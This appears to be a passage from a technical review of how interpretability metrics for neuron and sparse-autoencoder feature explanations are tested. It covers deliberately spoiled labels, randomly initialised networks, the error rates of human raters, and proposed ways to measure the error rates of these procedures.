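Oikarinen and colleagues took correct labels, which are lists recording whether each input fits, and made them worse by a known amount. The missing-labels test makes a label too narrow by giving each fitting input a 50% chance of losing its mark. The extra-labels test makes a label too broad by marking random other inputs until the number marked has about doubled. A good metric should give a lower score in both tests.

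The second and third columns of the table give the score each metric falls to, calculated for a neuron that starts with a perfect label and is active on a small share p of all inputs. The last two columns give the share of real neurons, in vision and language models, whose score fell by more than 0.001.

| Metric | Score, half the marks missing | Score, twice the marks | Noticed missing marks | Noticed extra marks |
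|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 46% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 1 − p/2 | 1 − p | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 1 − p/(2(1 − p)) | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 0.58 | usually 1 | 88% | 60% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests, which required a metric to register the change for over 90% of real neurons and over 90% of simulated ones. The five were F1, correlation over all inputs, and three related metrics. The sampling method from 2023 (last row) failed, confirming by experiment the weakness that Huang and colleagues had pointed out. Detection measures balanced accuracy when half of its texts are drawn at random from those on which the feature is inactive. For a feature active on one text in 1,000, a label that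 covers twice as many texts as it should lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005.

The extra marks were random, but a label that is too broad usually covers a wider category, such as "animal" instead of "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real wider categories and got essentially the same results. They also point out that tests on generated inputs unavoidably tend to favour labels that are too narrow, because a generator never marks everything that fits a label. FADE's separate purity score partly makes up for this.

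A further check used neurons whose meaning is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. Each test scored every pairing of neuron and label, and the check measured how consistently the right pairs scored highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0. Correlation over all inputs reached 0.88, F1 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on the half-top, half-random sample 0.66.

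These figures are for the metrics alone. The spoiled-label tests had correct marks for every input, but a test in practice relies on a model's guesses about a small sample, so its error rate is probably higher. Shuffled explanations, as in Chen's experiment, also test the scorer, but only against labels that are wrong about nearly everything.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. Scores for the random and trained versions of the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) overlapped, but the random versions of the smallest (70 million) scored lower than the trained one. The result for the smallest model fits an earlier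 finding that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

The high scores need not be mistakes. Even a random network can preserve patterns in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z says which few concepts are present, D holds their directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε,

which contains the same z with different directions. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on the word "cat", and the explanation "the word 'cat'" will be true of it. The score becomes misleading only when someone takes it as evidence that the network *learned* something about cats.

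Heap and colleagues ran a better test of false passes, using a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. This removed any stable link between words and activations, and the fuzzing scores fell to about chance. The result also suggests that the scorer wasn't relying much on the positions of the marks, which were still there.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the scores didn't reflect. Most features in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained networks the activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Fuzzing scores don't reflect this difference because a correct explanation of a single-token feature counts as much as any other correct explanation.

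Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some thousands of times more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

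Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most features. The recovery rate also depends heavily on the set-up. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, while the other types recovered almost none. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features it could use at a time was raised from 20 to 50.

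Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near random values. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE and, for each feature, judged 50 texts that activated it and 50 random texts that did not. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90, and a version that kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point scored 0.88. The two also scored about the same on RAVEL, with 0.72 for the ordinary SAE and 0.73 for the constrained version.

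"Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still allows a lot of learning. A direction of length 1 at this limit can have a component of length 0.6 along a learned direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter versions did worse. With the directions completely fixed, the RAVEL score was between 0.57 and 0.62. With the part of the SAE that decides which texts activate a feature fixed instead, only about 30% of features had an explanation score above 0.7.

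Even so, a high average explanation score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The explanations may be correct, since the SAE could still learn when each feature should be active in the near-random version. The RAVEL result is more troubling, because researchers use interventions to find out what the model relies on. RAVEL learns which combination of features to swap, and a dictionary of 73,728 nearly random directions may well contain a combination that works.

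### People as the reference

Without a known answer, the usual reference is human judgement, which is sometimes wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured its error rate for image models in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Paid raters said whether a picture fitted a label and were wrong 13% of the time, even for clear labels such as "lizard". If a label fits one picture in 1,000, raters with that error rate would wrongly accept about 130 pictures for each one that fits.

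Majority voting doesn't solve this. Suppose a label fits 1% of pictures and three raters make independent errors. If all three say yes, the probability that the picture fits is

0.01 × 0.87³ / (0.01 × 0.87³ + 0.99 × 0.13³) ≈ 0.75.

If only two raters say yes, the probability is about 0.06, even though a majority vote would accept the picture. The study therefore uses these probabilities instead of votes, which cuts the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five.

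Earlier human studies mostly showed raters the top-activating pictures, and so measured only recall. This study estimates the correlation over all pictures, which would cost about $600 for a single label if raters had to see every one. The researchers instead had a cheap image model guess which pictures fit the label. They showed raters mainly pictures where both the guess and the neuron's activation were far from average, then gave less weight to ratings of pictures they had oversampled more. Together, these steps reduced the estimated cost of their comparison from $108,000 to $720. The main weakness is that the cheap model may fail to recognise a kind of picture that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, in which case raters will seldom see such pictures. A text version would have the same problem with "2001" if its cheap model overlooked that year.

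In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the written explanation. A judge sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose did this themselves for 105 features and were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

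Human results on the odd-one-out task provide a reference for comparing tests of explanations. Fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human results, and detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48. This doesn't make detection the worse test, because the odd-one-out task measures whether a feature is coherent, and a coherent feature can have a bad explanation. When it does, a good test's score should differ from the human result. Fuzzing also resembles the human task in a way that detection doesn't, because in both the judge sees marked tokens, and the marks are random in texts that don't activate the feature.

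Paulo and Belrose's method could help find the cause of a poor score. If people easily spot the odd text but a scorer given the explanation does badly, the problem is probably the explanation or the scorer. If people can't spot it either, a better explanation may not exist.

### Procedures without a measured error rate

As of December 2026, most of the procedures that try to refute an explanation have no published error rate of this kind. Ma and colleagues found no genuine reasoning features, but a procedure that rejects everything would give the same result. Their finding would be more informative if they had also run their search on a feature known to detect reasoning. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia only on natural features, so nobody knows how often SAGE's reviewer accepts a wrong hypothesis or rejects a right one. The discrimination score and debates about features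 are still only proposals.

Intervention and reconstruction tests have been checked in part against known answers. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score separates real explanations from shuffled ones, and Makelov and colleagues' tiny network shows that an intervention can mislead, but neither result shows how often interventions mislead with real features. For reconstruction, Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on false summaries, which is close to a spoiled-explanation test, and the reconstruction score barely changed. Li and colleagues' control withholds the activations to test whether the answers depend on them. No one has known answers for checking claims about a model's unspoken beliefs.

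The missing measurement would be easy to make for tests that only predict activations. A short program that returns 8 on "2000" and 0 on everything else can stand in for a feature, so no network is needed. A tester could run the whole procedure, including the scorer, once with the correct label "2000" and once with the overly broad label "2000 and 2001". Repeating this for a few hundred such rules would show how often the procedure rejects correct labels and accepts wrong ones. Bills and colleagues built 19 artificial neurons as puzzles in 2023, too few to estimate a small error rate. Real features also have weak and stray activations, so the programs would need to include some, or the measured error rates would be too low.
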